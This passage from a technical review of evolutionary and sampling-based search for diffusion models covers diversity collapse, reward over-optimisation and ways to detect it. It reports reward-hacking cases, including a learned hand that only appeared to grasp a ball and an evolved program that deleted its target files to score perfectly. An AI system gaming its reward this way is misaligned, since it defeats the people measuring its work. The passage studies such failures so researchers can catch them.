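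The ESS determines how fast this happens. Two survivors drawn independently have the same parent with probability w_1² + … + w_N², which is exactly 1/ESS. In the four-candidate example, that is 30% at α = 1 and 74% at α = 0.25. Now trace the survivors backwards. While k separate lines remain, k(k − 1)/2 pairs could merge, so the next merger takes about 2 × ESS / (k(k − 1)) rounds. Adding up the waits from N lines down to one gives:

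rounds to a common ancestor ≈ 2 × ESS × (1 − 1/N)

With 16 candidates, the expected time to a common ancestor is 30 rounds if the weights are always equal and 15 if the ESS is always 8. This estimate comes from Kingman's coalescent, a model of family trees in population genetics. Koskela, Johansen and Jenkins (2018), in *Asymptotic genealogies of interacting particle systems*, proved that, under certain conditions, the family trees of resampled particles approach this model as the number of particles grows. The model is only a rough guide for small populations. For four particles with an ESS of 2, it predicts a common ancestor after about three rounds. The Feynman–Kac steering runs described earlier used four particles and resampled about every 20 steps in a 100-step run, so their final images may often have shared an ancestor.

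With a stochastic sampler, copies of the same ancestor can still become very different samples if they are made early in denoising, but copies made late stay similar. Losing lineages therefore reduces diversity most when it happens late in denoising.

Selection can do more harm in the text models that Ahmadi and colleagues studied, because these models never revise a word once they have filled it in. All descendants of a candidate therefore keep the text it had when it was copied. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ordinary resampling left an average of 5.2 of the 16 original lineages with LLaDA-1.5 and only 1.1 with Dream-7B.

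### The collapse of CoSyNE's population

Jajal and colleagues tracked the standard deviation of the rewards in each population over 50 search steps. It started high and fell rapidly for the genetic algorithm CoSyNE, but stayed moderate throughout for the evolution strategy SNES. They also ran CoSyNE with a population of 16 and tournaments of two, four and eight, and the larger tournaments reduced the spread faster. This fits the estimated takeover times of 5.5, 2.7 and 1.8 generations for those tournament sizes.

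The spread of rewards is only a proxy for the variety of images, as Jajal and colleagues acknowledge. Two very different images can have the same reward. In their DrawBench experiments, no method scored above about 2.0 on ImageReward, so a population's rewards must bunch together as they approach that level, however varied the images are. This affects CoSyNE more than SNES, because CoSyNE's median reward was much higher.

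The images are better evidence. Jajal and colleagues show that the images within CoSyNE's populations became nearly identical for randomly chosen prompts, with both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion 3. They also saw this with SNES, but less often.

SNES starts its search with variations on a single image, whereas CoSyNE starts with much more variety and loses most of it, so SNES's steadier spread doesn't show that it covers more modes. Jajal and colleagues recommend evolution strategies for long runs because these methods keep exploring, but after 50 steps CoSyNE still had a slightly higher best ImageReward, 1.78 against 1.74 for SNES.

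### EvoSearch's diversity test

He and colleagues measured variety directly. They chose ten DrawBench prompts at random, generated ten images per prompt with each method at 100 times the usual computation, and measured the distances between the images' CLIP features:

| Method | Reward | Distance between images |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Particle resampling | 0.13 | 0.94 |
| EvoSearch | 0.18 | 1.34 |

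EvoSearch had both the highest reward and the most varied images. He et al. attribute this to its continued exploration of new states. In their examples, EvoSearch's images show a wider range of backgrounds and poses.

The test is too small to settle the question. The ten images for each prompt form 45 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent, so the effective sample size is ten, the number of prompts. The paper doesn't report error bars or results for each prompt. If EvoSearch had been more varied on eight of the ten prompts, a simple sign test would give a p-value of 0.11, not significant at the usual 5% level. The rewards in this test are also far below the average ImageReward of 1.25 to 1.45 that EvoSearch reached on DrawBench with a similar budget, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

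It is also unclear whether each set of ten images came from one run or from ten. If it was one run, best-of-N should have had an advantage, because its images all start from unrelated noises, while images from the other two methods can share ancestors. If it was ten runs, the images from every method start from unrelated noises, and selection doesn't explain why best-of-N should be the least varied. Some of the extra distance may come from distorted images, since EvoSearch's mutations add slightly more noise than the network expects. A comparison with ordinary samples would help test this, but the table doesn't include one.

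He and colleagues also tested mode coverage in a two-dimensional toy problem whose reward was highest on a circle of radius 2. EvoSearch reached all the modes of the target and had the best average reward, while best-of-N and particle resampling covered only some regions. This shows only that the method can preserve several modes in a simple case, because a modest population can cover a plane much more easily than the space of images.

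### Weaker selection

Smaller tournaments slow the takeover, and so does letting a tournament's loser win occasionally, as *On the Influence of Selection Operators on Performances in Cellular Genetic Algorithms* (2008) found in simulations. These changes also slow improvement. *Selection Policies for Equal-Byte Mixed-Precision Quantization of Small Language Models* (2026) measured both effects, though not in a diffusion model. Its search chose how many bits to use for different parts of a compressed language model. Over 30 generations, tournaments reduced the average number of differences between candidates from 70.8 to 14.8 and the model's error from 3.774 to 3.739. A selection rule called Alternis kept about twice as much diversity (an average of 30.2 differences) but achieved a sixth of the improvement. The two searches may have differed in other ways, so selection pressure may not explain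 the whole gap.

In particle resampling, a larger α has a similar effect to a smaller tournament. Resampling less often also preserves diversity, because each round loses about a third of the candidates even when their weights are equal. *Specificity-Aware Diffusion Steering via Variance-Reduced Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) uses eight particles and resamples only when the effective sample size (ESS) falls below 30% of the population, with at least ten denoising steps between rounds. Checking the ESS requires a value estimate at every step, but *Multilevel and Sequential Monte Carlo for Training-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2026) avoids that computation by resampling at fixed times, mostly in the middle of denoising.

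Ahmadi and colleagues change the resampling rule to split candidates with very large weights into copies, leave those with moderate weights alone, and drop those with small weights only some of the time. The survivors keep unequal weights, so a weak candidate can survive without counting as much as a strong one. The method also raises very small weights to 1/N of the largest before resampling. This shifts the result slightly away from the intended distribution but requires no extra network evaluations.

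On GSM8K with LLaDA-1.5, the number of surviving lines rose from 5.2 to 10.0. The share of problems with at least one correct candidate increased in all twelve combinations of model, reward and benchmark, by 1.8 to 25.6 percentage points. Final accuracy also rose in eleven of the twelve when a reward model chose the answer.

Searches that preserved diversity did better in the text experiments and worse in the compression experiment. Diversity is more valuable when the program is likely to eliminate a good candidate by mistake. This plausibly explains the difference, because the text search scores unfinished answers, so its low scores are often wrong, while the compression search scores complete candidates.

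### Stronger mutation and fresh candidates

To keep a population diverse, mutation has to separate relatives faster than selection multiplies them. Under EvoSearch's rule for mutating starting noise, two candidates whose last common ancestor was g generations ago have a correlation of (1 − β²)^g, where β sets the mutation strength. With β = 0.3, the correlation is still 0.75 after three generations, which is about how long the best candidate's descendants need to take over a population of 50 when parents are chosen in tournaments of five. With β = 0.5, it would be 0.42, but each child's correlation with its parent would also fall from 0.95 to 0.87, making the child less likely to inherit a high reward. He et al. acknowledge this trade-off but don't report results for different values of β.

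A compromise is to increase mutation only when the population has collapsed. *Genetic Algorithms and the Search for Viable String Vacua* (2014) did this in a search for models in theoretical physics. It also suggests a crowding penalty, which lowers the fitness of candidates with many close neighbours.

New random candidates restore more variety than mutation does. *MindPilot* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) searches for images that evoke a chosen pattern of brain activity, and samples new images in each round in addition to using crossover and mutation. But newcomers rarely survive once the rest of the population has improved. In the experiments of Jajal and colleagues, the best of 240 random images had about the same ImageReward as the median of CoSyNE's final population, so very roughly only one newcomer in 240 would reach that median. Newcomers therefore need a few generations of protection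 from competition, or most of the computation used on them is wasted.

### Separate populations

A program can divide its candidates into several populations that evolve separately. A winning candidate can then take over only its own population, and different populations may find different modes. However, each population starts with fewer candidates, which is a serious drawback for EvoSearch because it did noticeably worse when it began with few random noises.

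Groups that never exchange samples can also get stuck. *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (Oh, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports this for chains of small random changes to the starting noise, a method related to evolutionary search. The paper compares picking the best of four separate chains with tempering, in which chains under weak selection pressure swap states with chains under stronger pressure. On difficult prompts that asked for a given number of objects, swapping reduced the average counting error from 2.46 to 1.73 with the same number of reward evaluations.

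DEMO's populations have different roles, and Sun and colleagues tested a version with only the population of molecules that already contain both required fragments. With EDM and two orbital energies as the objectives, its hypervolume was almost unchanged (0.500 compared with 0.502), but the share of molecules that were both unique and acceptable fell from 79% to 32%. In a harder task with three objectives, the hypervolume fell from 0.387 to 0.137. The extra populations therefore increased variety without lowering the reward, and in the harder task they also made the search much more effective.

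### Selecting for structural difference

Many algorithms for optimising competing objectives are designed to keep their candidates' scores spread out. This doesn't guarantee diverse molecules, because near-copies can have slightly different properties and so different scores.

DEMO instead compares the molecules themselves. Its distance measure gives equal weight to the pattern of bonded atoms and the three-dimensional shape. DEMO builds the next generation one molecule at a time, choosing the fittest candidate at least 0.05 away from every molecule already chosen. If no candidate is far enough away, it ignores the limit for that choice.

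Sun and colleagues compared this rule with SPEA2, a standard algorithm that spreads candidates out by their objective values. They also tested a version of SPEA2 that used structural distance, but only as a secondary consideration after fitness. The results for polarisability and energy gap with GeoLDM were:

| Selection rule | Hypervolume | Unique molecules |
|---|---|---|
| SPEA2 | 0.758 | 31% |
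| SPEA2 with structural distance | 0.759 | 28% |
| DEMO's minimum distance | 0.764 | 90% |

The minimum distance tripled the share of unique molecules without reducing hypervolume. Using structure as a secondary criterion didn't help, because fitness still determined almost every choice. Uniqueness is a weak measure, since changing one atom is enough to make a molecule unique. But DEMO's molecules with EDM also had more distinct scaffolds, the ring systems and links that form a molecule's core. The advantage was smaller in tasks with three objectives. In one, 98% of SPEA2's molecules were already unique.

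In a task with required fragments, removing the minimum distance gave the highest hypervolume, but most of the molecules were duplicates. Larger minimum distances produced more unique molecules and slightly lower hypervolume. The distance measure needs to reflect the differences users care about. An image search could use CLIP features, but two images with similar features can still differ in a way that matters to the user, such as which side the dog is on.

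### When lost diversity is harmless

A user who wants one good image loses nothing if the final population contains 16 near-copies of it. CoSyNE achieved the highest ImageReward in the main comparison even though its populations collapsed. For a user who wants one image, collapse is harmful only if it happens before the search finds a good region, because later rounds can then make only small improvements to a mediocre image.

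A user who wants several different images can do a separate run for each, though four runs take four times the computation. Each run starts with new noise and an unchanged model, whereas diversity lost through reward fine-tuning affects every later sample. Separate runs don't help if the reward favours the same mode every time, as with the dog on the left.

Drug discovery needs varied results because the simulated scores are imperfect and similar molecules are likely to fail laboratory tests for the same reason. Mode coverage matters most when researchers want to know the proportions, such as how often a protein takes each of two shapes. A search that always returns the higher-scoring shape can't be used to estimate those proportions, however accurate its structures are.

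## When a higher reward stops meaning a better sample

A search selects on the measured reward, but the user wants a quality that the reward only approximates. Over-optimisation begins when raising the reward further no longer improves that quality, or reduces it. The problem is milder when the reward only exaggerates the improvement, because the user still gets a better sample. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reward hacking as the more serious case, in which performance on the true objective gets worse. It also notes that each image reward measures only part of what people want, such as visual appeal or agreement with the prompt.

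Over-optimisation is different from diversity collapse. A search on CLIPScore might return ten very different pictures that all exploit the reward by including the words of the prompt as lettering. Conversely, a population that has lost its diversity can consist entirely of excellent images.

### An output that fools the reward

In the earlier three-output example, A, B and C had rewards of 0, 1 and 3. Suppose their true worth is 0, 1 and 0, so that C only fools the reward. The expected worth is then just the probability of B, and it changes as follows when the tilted target puts more weight on reward:

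| | Probability of C | Expected reward | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tilt | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| α = 2 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| α = 1 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.59 | 2.07 | 0.31 |
| α = 1/3 | 0.93 | 2.84 | 0.07 |

A mild tilt mainly moves probability from A to B, because C is rare. But the tilt also multiplies the odds of C against B by exp(2/α), so C dominates once α is small enough. Expected worth peaks near α = 0.84 and then falls as α decreases further, while expected reward keeps rising. At α = 0.5 the samples are still slightly better than the model's own, so comparing them only with ordinary samples would not reveal that a weaker tilt does better.

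Best-of-N follows the same pattern. It returns B if the N samples include at least one B and no C. The probability of this is 0.99^N − 0.70^N, which is 0.88 for N = 10, 0.37 for N = 100 and 0.05 for N = 300.

### Curves measured on language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the best-known measurements of this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracing a whole curve with human judgements would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons between texts, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. Finally, they optimised the proxy score and tracked how the gold score changed.

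Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-N: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b, which the paper calls α and β, depend on the proxy. Under best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. The divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, so it grows slowly, from 5.9 at N = 1,000 to 10.0 at N = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results well up to N = 60,000.

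Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave better gold scores. In reinforcement learning, penalising the divergence had about the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall on their own. If quality and the proxy's errors are independent and normally distributed, a gain in the proxy score brings an average gain in quality equal to this fraction of it:

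Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

When the true reward and the proxy's random error have equal variances, half of the gain in proxy reward is real. Errors of this kind make progress slower than it looks but never reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mostly to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on, where a pattern such as "longer answers are better" no longer holds.

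*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preference data without a separate reward model. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) studies beam search, which extends several partial texts and keeps those with the highest scores. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be an overestimate, so a wider search can make the result worse.

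These experiments all used text, and the gold score in Gao's study came from another network, not from people. They make a similar rise and fall in quality plausible for images, but don't show how large a search has to be before the fall begins.

### Rewarding small files

The clearest failure with a frozen diffusion model comes from the DrawBench tests described earlier, in which Jajal and colleagues also searched for images with small JPEG files. The smallest file per prompt averaged 66.9 kB with best-of-240, 38.7 kB with CoSyNE, and 18.3 kB with PGPE. CoSyNE, the genetic algorithm, and PGPE, one of the two evolution strategies, both searched over rotations of the noise. Jajal and colleagues inspected PGPE's images and found that they were consistently near-uniform and did not reflect the prompt.

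This reward left out everything else the user wanted, although it had no errors to exploit. Keeping the starting noise at its normal length, as rotations do, didn't prevent the failure. When PGPE searched the noise directly, its files averaged 88.3 kB, worse than best-of-240, so the failure appeared only where the search was effective.

Kim, Gouk and Hospedales (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation*, measured how much a similar search harms other scores. They compared two methods that leave the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5 unchanged. Direct Noise Optimisation (DNO) adjusts the noise using gradients, and their own method, Null-TTA, adjusts the vector that represents an empty prompt.

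| | File size | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 81.5 kB | 0.34 | 5.24 |
| DNO | 30.1 kB | −1.54 | 3.99 |
| Null-TTA | 33.7 kB | −0.89 | 4.65 |

Under ImageReward's preference formula, a 1.88-point drop means people would prefer the ordinary image about 87% of the time. Two other preference scores also fell. Neither method is evolutionary, but the experiment confirms that a search can make images much worse without changing the model.

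### Searching on one scorer and checking the others

Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, tested whether searching for images that score highly on one learned scorer also raises their scores on others. They generated images with Flux.1-dev for the DrawBench prompts and picked the best of 96 for each prompt. They also had the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash grade each image from 0 to 100 on five criteria, including accuracy, visual quality and originality.

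| Scorer used in the search | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.3 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.0 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.2 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.1 |
| All three combined | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.2 |

Searching on either the aesthetic score or CLIPScore slightly lowered the other. Ma and colleagues call this verifier hacking, where the verifier is the scorer that guides the search. However, Gemini's grade rose in every case, so these results look more like trade-offs than a general loss of quality.

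Whether such a trade-off counts as over-optimisation depends on what the user wants. On T2I-CompBench, which tests whether images show the requested colours, shapes and arrangements, searching for a higher aesthetic score lowered five of the six scores. Texture fell the most, from 0.629 to 0.583. A more attractive image with the wrong texture is worse for a user who needs the prompt followed exactly.

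Gemini's grade showed no sign of peaking on DrawBench. With the combined scorer, it rose from 85.2 after 4 search iterations to 86.4 after 16 and 88.1 after 64. The visual quality score barely changed, and most of the gain was in originality, emotional resonance and accuracy.

Ma and colleagues did find a reversal on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into classes, when they searched for images that a classifier would confidently assign to the requested class. Beyond a certain number of candidates, FID got worse even though the Inception Score, another standard quality measure, kept improving. Separate measurements showed that the images became more realistic but covered less of the variety in real photographs, so the worse FID came mostly from a loss of diversity rather than from worse individual images.

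### EvoSearch on measures it did not optimise

He and colleagues optimised VideoReward and then scored the videos on six held-out measures from the benchmarks VBench and VBench-2.0. The table gives the change from ordinary sampling, in points on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Held-out measure | Wan 1.3B, best-of-N | Wan 1.3B, particle resampling | Wan 1.3B, EvoSearch | HunyuanVideo, EvoSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
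| Requested changes over time | +2.20 | 0.00 | +3.30 | −1.10 |
| Following long prompts (semantic) | −3.16 | −4.16 | −1.32 | −1.19 |
| Human figures | +4.60 | +3.15 | +3.86 | +4.35 |
| Unusual compositions | +6.63 | +1.35 | +13.49 | +3.48 |
| Physics | −8.34 | −8.03 | −6.9 | +5.44 |
| Aesthetic score | +0.83 | +0.53 | +0.34 | +0.44 |
| Average | +0.45 | −1.20 | +2.12 | +1.90 |

EvoSearch had the best average on both models, but its gain on Wan came entirely from the measure of unusual compositions, such as an owl with the body of a tiger. The average of the other five measures fell by 0.15.

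The drop in the physics score on Wan, from 64.44% to 57.5%, may be due to chance. These percentages match the fractions 29/45 and 23/40, so each score probably rests on only about 40 videos. If so, the standard error of the difference is about 11 points, which is larger than the drop itself. All three searches scored below ordinary sampling, but they were compared with the same baseline score, so they aren't three independent confirmations of a drop.

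The semantic score fell less but more consistently, under all three methods and on both models. This is somewhat better evidence of a real side effect, though again the paper gives no error bars. *LatSearch* (2026) reports a different weakness in its example videos, where searching on VideoReward produced results that matched the prompt well but had poor motion.

He and colleagues searched for images with high CLIPScores and checked the results with other scorers. EvoSearch generally did better than best-of-N and particle resampling on these held-out metrics. It lowered the aesthetic score, as also happened in Ma and colleagues' experiments, but by less than particle resampling did.

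He et al. suggest that greater diversity makes EvoSearch less prone to reward hacking. Diversity could help a search avoid settling on the first exploit it finds, but selection still favours the highest-scoring samples, so if an exploit scores best, a varied population only makes the search more likely to find it.

### How to detect over-optimisation

The usual way to test whether a higher reward still means a better sample is to use a held-out metric, one that the search did not optimise. *Flash-BoN* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) recommends separate models for search and evaluation, because a search can overfit to a model that does both. The test is most informative at several search budgets, since a single comparison with ordinary sampling can miss a peak in the held-out metric, as the three-output example showed.

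Different scorers can share errors. HPSv2, CLIPScore and the LAION aesthetic score all build on CLIP, so an error in how CLIP represents an image may affect all three. Suppose that two scores are each the sum of true quality, an error they share and an error of their own, and that these parts are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. If a search using only the first score raises it by 3 points, the second score rises by 2 on average and true quality by only 1, so half of the gain in the second score comes from the shared error. Scorers trained on similar human ratings can have this problem even if their networks differ.

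Held-out metrics can also become outdated. GenEval uses an object detector to check whether an image contains what the prompt asked for. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026) describes work that replaced this detector with a vision-language model because the detector's scores diverged from human judgements for images from stronger generators.

But vision-language models can be poor judges too. When Rawal and colleagues used one to score images from 1 to 10, images tied for the top score on more than 80% of prompts, and at least 20 images tied on roughly 30% of prompts. Comparing images in pairs separated them better but required more computation.

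Human judges avoid most of these shared flaws, but they need to compare optimised samples with ordinary ones. Annotators in the EvoSearch study compared EvoSearch only with best-of-N and particle resampling, so they couldn't have detected damage common to all three. The 16 participants in Kim and colleagues' study also compared only optimised images. People can also prefer something that merely looks right. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without doing so.

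Automatic and human evaluations are more convincing when they agree. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (2026) reports gains over best-of-N on both. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) shows how far the two can differ, in a comparison of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version fine-tuned by reinforcement learning. On some kinds of prompt, a person choosing from three of the original model's images got a correct one as often as the fine-tuned model did with a single image. An automatic judge needed 16 images to do about as well. The paper therefore recommends checking selected images by hand.

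Direct inspection revealed the near-uniform PGPE images and is often the quickest way to find an obvious exploit. *Reward hacking and Goodhart's law by evolutionary algorithms* repeats an example from evolved computer programs. The fitness function compared each program's output with target files, and many programs suddenly achieved perfect scores. Researchers examined them and found that one program had deleted the targets. Inspection works less well for subtle flaws. For example, nobody can tell from a picture of a molecule whether it will bind to a protein.

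### Combining several rewards

An output that exploits a flaw in one scorer may not score highly on another. Ma and colleagues ranked the candidates separately by aesthetic score, CLIPScore and ImageReward, and picked the one with the best average rank. This improved all three scores and gave the highest Gemini grade in their DrawBench test. Using ranks also keeps the scorer with the widest range from dominating the total, as it can when raw scores are added.

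The three-output example shows why it matters how scorers are combined. Suppose a second scorer gives A, B and C their true worths of 0, 1 and 0. Averaging the two scores gives 0, 1 and 1.5, so C still comes first. At α = 0.5, using this average instead of the original reward raises expected worth from 0.31 to 0.70, but expected worth still approaches zero as α does. Averaging the ranks or taking the lower of the two scores puts B first, though none of these rules helps if both scorers overrate C.

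Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide to the evolutionary system AlphaEvolve, warns about the same weakness in weighted sums. A search may raise one component and ignore the rest, or accept a penalty because the gain elsewhere is larger. The guide recommends adjusting the weights after trial runs. Kim and colleagues varied the weights on two preference scores, HPSv2 and PickScore, and got a smooth range of trade-offs between them. But both scorers predict human preferences, so they may share errors.

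Combining a good reward with others can also worsen the results. On T2I-CompBench, searching with ImageReward alone beat searching with the combined scorer in all six categories. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the aesthetic score, which is irrelevant to what that benchmark tests.

A more deliberate way to combine rewards is to use each component for a different purpose. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) combines a preference score, a check for requested content, a check for unwanted additions, and a penalty for exploits that the developers have already seen. The paper uses this reward for training, but a search could use the same components. The penalty doesn't cover new exploits, though search may help find them. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) suggests using search to expose a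 scorer's weaknesses and then training a more robust scorer.

Each scorer added to the reward leaves one fewer for checking the result. Ma and colleagues brought in Gemini as a check because their combined search had already used the other three scorers.

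## Whether an unchanged model limits over-optimisation

Some researchers leave a model's weights alone partly to avoid over-optimisation. *Noise Hypernetworks*, for example, is a method that changes only the distribution of the starting noise. *Noise Hypernetworks* (2025) gives as one reason that fine-tuning a generator without proper regularisation can yield unrealistic samples with high rewards. The argument for leaving the weights alone goes roughly like this:

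1. The weights are fixed, so every output of the search is one that the model can make.
2. The outputs that the model can make are mostly realistic.
3. A search therefore can't go far wrong, whatever reward it uses.

The near-uniform images that PGPE found when it searched for small files show that the conclusion is too strong. But the argument is partly right, since unrealistic outputs are rare under the model and some search methods have great difficulty reaching them.

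### What an unchanged model can make

A model with fixed weights produces an output for every input, including inputs that ordinary sampling almost never supplies. A deterministic sampler with small enough steps can also be run backwards, so almost any array of numbers, even pure static, has a starting noise that leads to it. Fixing the weights therefore rules out very few outputs. Ordinary samples look realistic because random draws almost never hit starting noise that leads to an unrealistic output, but a search changes that probability.

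*Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (2024) reports a toy problem in which every sample lay outside the model's distribution after 1,000 gradient steps on the noise, although the weights had not changed. The paper attributes this to noise that had drifted into improbable regions, where the network's estimates can be badly wrong.

How far a search moves from the model's ordinary samples depends on the method. *Trust-Region Noise Search for Black-Box Alignment of Diffusion and Flow Models* (Schweiger, Cremers and Ram, 2026) compared several methods on one unchanged molecule generator, with three target properties. Of the ordinary samples, 88% were stable molecules. The share was 86% after the paper's own search, which perturbs the best starting noises, and 84% after a random search, but only 68% after a gradient-based method.

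*MIRA* (2025) shows that tiny changes to the starting noise can produce markedly different images for the same prompt, so keeping each noise array close to an ordinary one isn't enough. Limiting the distribution of the noise works better. If the search's noise distribution has a KL divergence of 3 from the standard Gaussian, the distribution of finished images has a divergence of at most 3 from the model's own, because passing two distributions through the same sampler can't make them easier to tell apart. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) uses a bound of this kind to train a network that adjusts the noise.

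Even a small divergence can do harm if the reward is wrong for common outputs. Suppose a prompt asks for four dogs, the model draws three dogs half the time and four the other half, and the reward is wrongly higher for three. A search can then return three dogs every time while diverging from the model by only log 2, or 0.69. These images are realistic and common under the model, so no reasonable limit on divergence would prevent the error. *GARDO* (2025), a training method, concentrates its divergence penalty on samples whose reward is uncertain. A search could do something similar by lowering the rewards of such samples.

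### The divergence of best-of-N

The formula given earlier for the divergence of best-of-N has a short derivation. Let u be the fraction of the model's outputs that score below a given sample. If no two outputs have the same reward, u is uniform between 0 and 1 for an ordinary sample. The best of N samples has the largest of N such values, which has density N u^(N−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

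KL = log N + (N − 1) E[log u] = log N − (N − 1)/N

The last step uses E[log u] = −1/N for the best of N samples. The divergence is 0.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at N = 4, 4.5 at N = 240 and 6.8 at N = 2,500. Each doubling of N adds at most 0.69 nats.

The density N u^(N−1) never exceeds N, so best-of-N can't make any kind of output more than N times as likely as before. If one image in a million gets a misleadingly high reward, best-of-240 returns such an image at most 240 times in a million. This bound supports the argument for an unchanged model when errors are rare, but it gives little protection against more common errors, such as output C in the three-output example, which has a probability of 0.01.

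Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the divergence. Their counterexample has two equally likely outputs with rewards 0 and 1. When N is large, best-of-N almost always returns the better one, so the divergence never exceeds 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when the N samples are unlikely to include repeats, as with images, provided their rewards also differ. With a pass-or-fail reward, the divergence can't exceed log(1/p), where p is the fraction of the model's images that pass.

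Best-of-N can lose variety even when the divergence in this direction is low. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also bounds the divergence in the opposite direction, from the model to best-of-N, by N − 1 − log N. At N = 240 that is about 234 nats, which is so large because best-of-240 almost never returns the mediocre outputs that make up most of the model's distribution.

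### Why evolution can go further

Best-of-N draws every candidate independently from the model. An evolutionary search starts each round from the samples selected in the previous round, so it can reach a very rare output through a series of fairly likely changes.

Suppose a reward counts how many of ten independent features an image has, and each feature appears in a tenth of the model's images. Only one image in ten billion has all ten, so best-of-N would need billions of draws to find one. A search could instead start from an image with none of the features, redraw one randomly chosen feature at a time and reject any change that lowers the count. It would need about 290 attempts on average to get all ten. Its output distribution would then have a KL divergence of 23 nats from the model's, while best-of-290 can reach at most 4.7 nats.

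Real images don't divide so neatly, and mutating the noise changes many features at once. CoSyNE's modest lead over best-of-240 suggests actual searches gain far less than this. But the example shows why the number of images scored doesn't limit the divergence the way it does for best-of-N.

A much weaker limit applies if mutation preserves the Gaussian distribution, as EvoSearch's mutation of starting noise does. Mutation then can't increase the divergence, and each selection among M candidates can make any kind of output at most M times as likely, or M^G times over G rounds. With 15 rounds of 16 candidates, an output could become up to about 10¹⁸ times as likely, and the divergence could reach 42 nats. The corresponding limits for best-of-240 are 240 times and 4.5 nats. The weaker limit doesn't hold for EvoSearch's mutation of intermediate states, because this adds more noise than the model's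 own process would.

Evolutionary search doesn't generally sample from the tilted target either, because tournament selection doesn't depend on α. Further rounds also continue to select for higher scores and don't settle at a chosen balance between reward and divergence.

A different selection rule would fix this. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) expresses the tilted target in terms of the starting noise, reweighting each noise array by exp(r/α), where r is the reward of the image it produces. A program could sample from this distribution by using EvoSearch's noise mutation, always accepting a child that scores higher than its parent and accepting one that scores lower by Δ with probability exp(−Δ/α). This is the Metropolis rule, and its long-run distribution is the tilted target. But it may need very many steps to reach that distribution, and it would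 often abandon a high-scoring sample that an evolutionary search would keep.

### EvoSearch's Gaussian-mixture test

He and colleagues state the tilted target as their aim, but they also want to explore beyond the pretrained model's distribution. These goals conflict because the tilted target penalises outputs that are rare under the pretrained model. The two-dimensional toy problem described earlier shows that they gave priority to exploration. They trained a small diffusion model on a mixture of Gaussians and described the high-reward distribution as unseen. They considered EvoSearch successful because it covered all the modes with an average reward of −0.74, where 0 is the maximum. They criticised methods that retrain the model for relying too heavily on what it had already learned.

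In this toy problem, it is useful to reach regions where the model puts little probability, and doing so is harmless because the reward is an exact formula that is equally accurate everywhere. A learned image reward is likely to be least accurate on unusual images, and with an imperfect reward, reaching such regions also makes over-optimisation easier.

### Is sampling safer than maximising?

Writers on AI safety have debated whether conditional sampling avoids the dangers of maximising a score. Conditional sampling draws outputs from the model's distribution and keeps only those that meet some standard.

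Defenders of this approach point out that adjusting an image purely to maximise a face classifier's score gives bizarre results, whereas a diffusion model steered by the same classifier draws realistic faces. They argue that a good essay should likewise be sampled from the distribution of good essays, so that the generator supplies the qualities that the scoring model was not trained to measure.

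Critics reply that the generator keeps outputs realistic by keeping them typical. This works for faces because they are common in the training data. One critic predicts that if a model were trained on every kind of image except faces, the same steering would produce strange faces or none. An outstanding essay is also unusual, so producing one depends heavily on whether the judge's scores reflect real quality.

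Critics also argue that conditioning on a sufficiently rare event is just another form of optimisation. Suppose random button presses beat the first boss of a video game once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. A perfect model of random play would assign winning games their correct, tiny probability, and conditioning on a win would find them. But a million random games would almost certainly include no wins, so nothing in that data would make a trained model's predictions about winning games reliable.

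Part of the disagreement is about how rare the desired outputs are. Conditioning on an event of probability p shifts the distribution by a KL divergence of exactly log(1/p), which is 4.6 nats for one output in a hundred and 230 nats for one in 10¹⁰⁰. The training data probably contain many examples of the more common kind and none of the rarer kind. However, an image generator can combine familiar parts into a scene absent from its training data. The defenders' case is therefore strong for mild steering and for new combinations of familiar things. It weakens as the search goes further, and an evolutionary search can go further by running for more generations.

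### DAS and tempering

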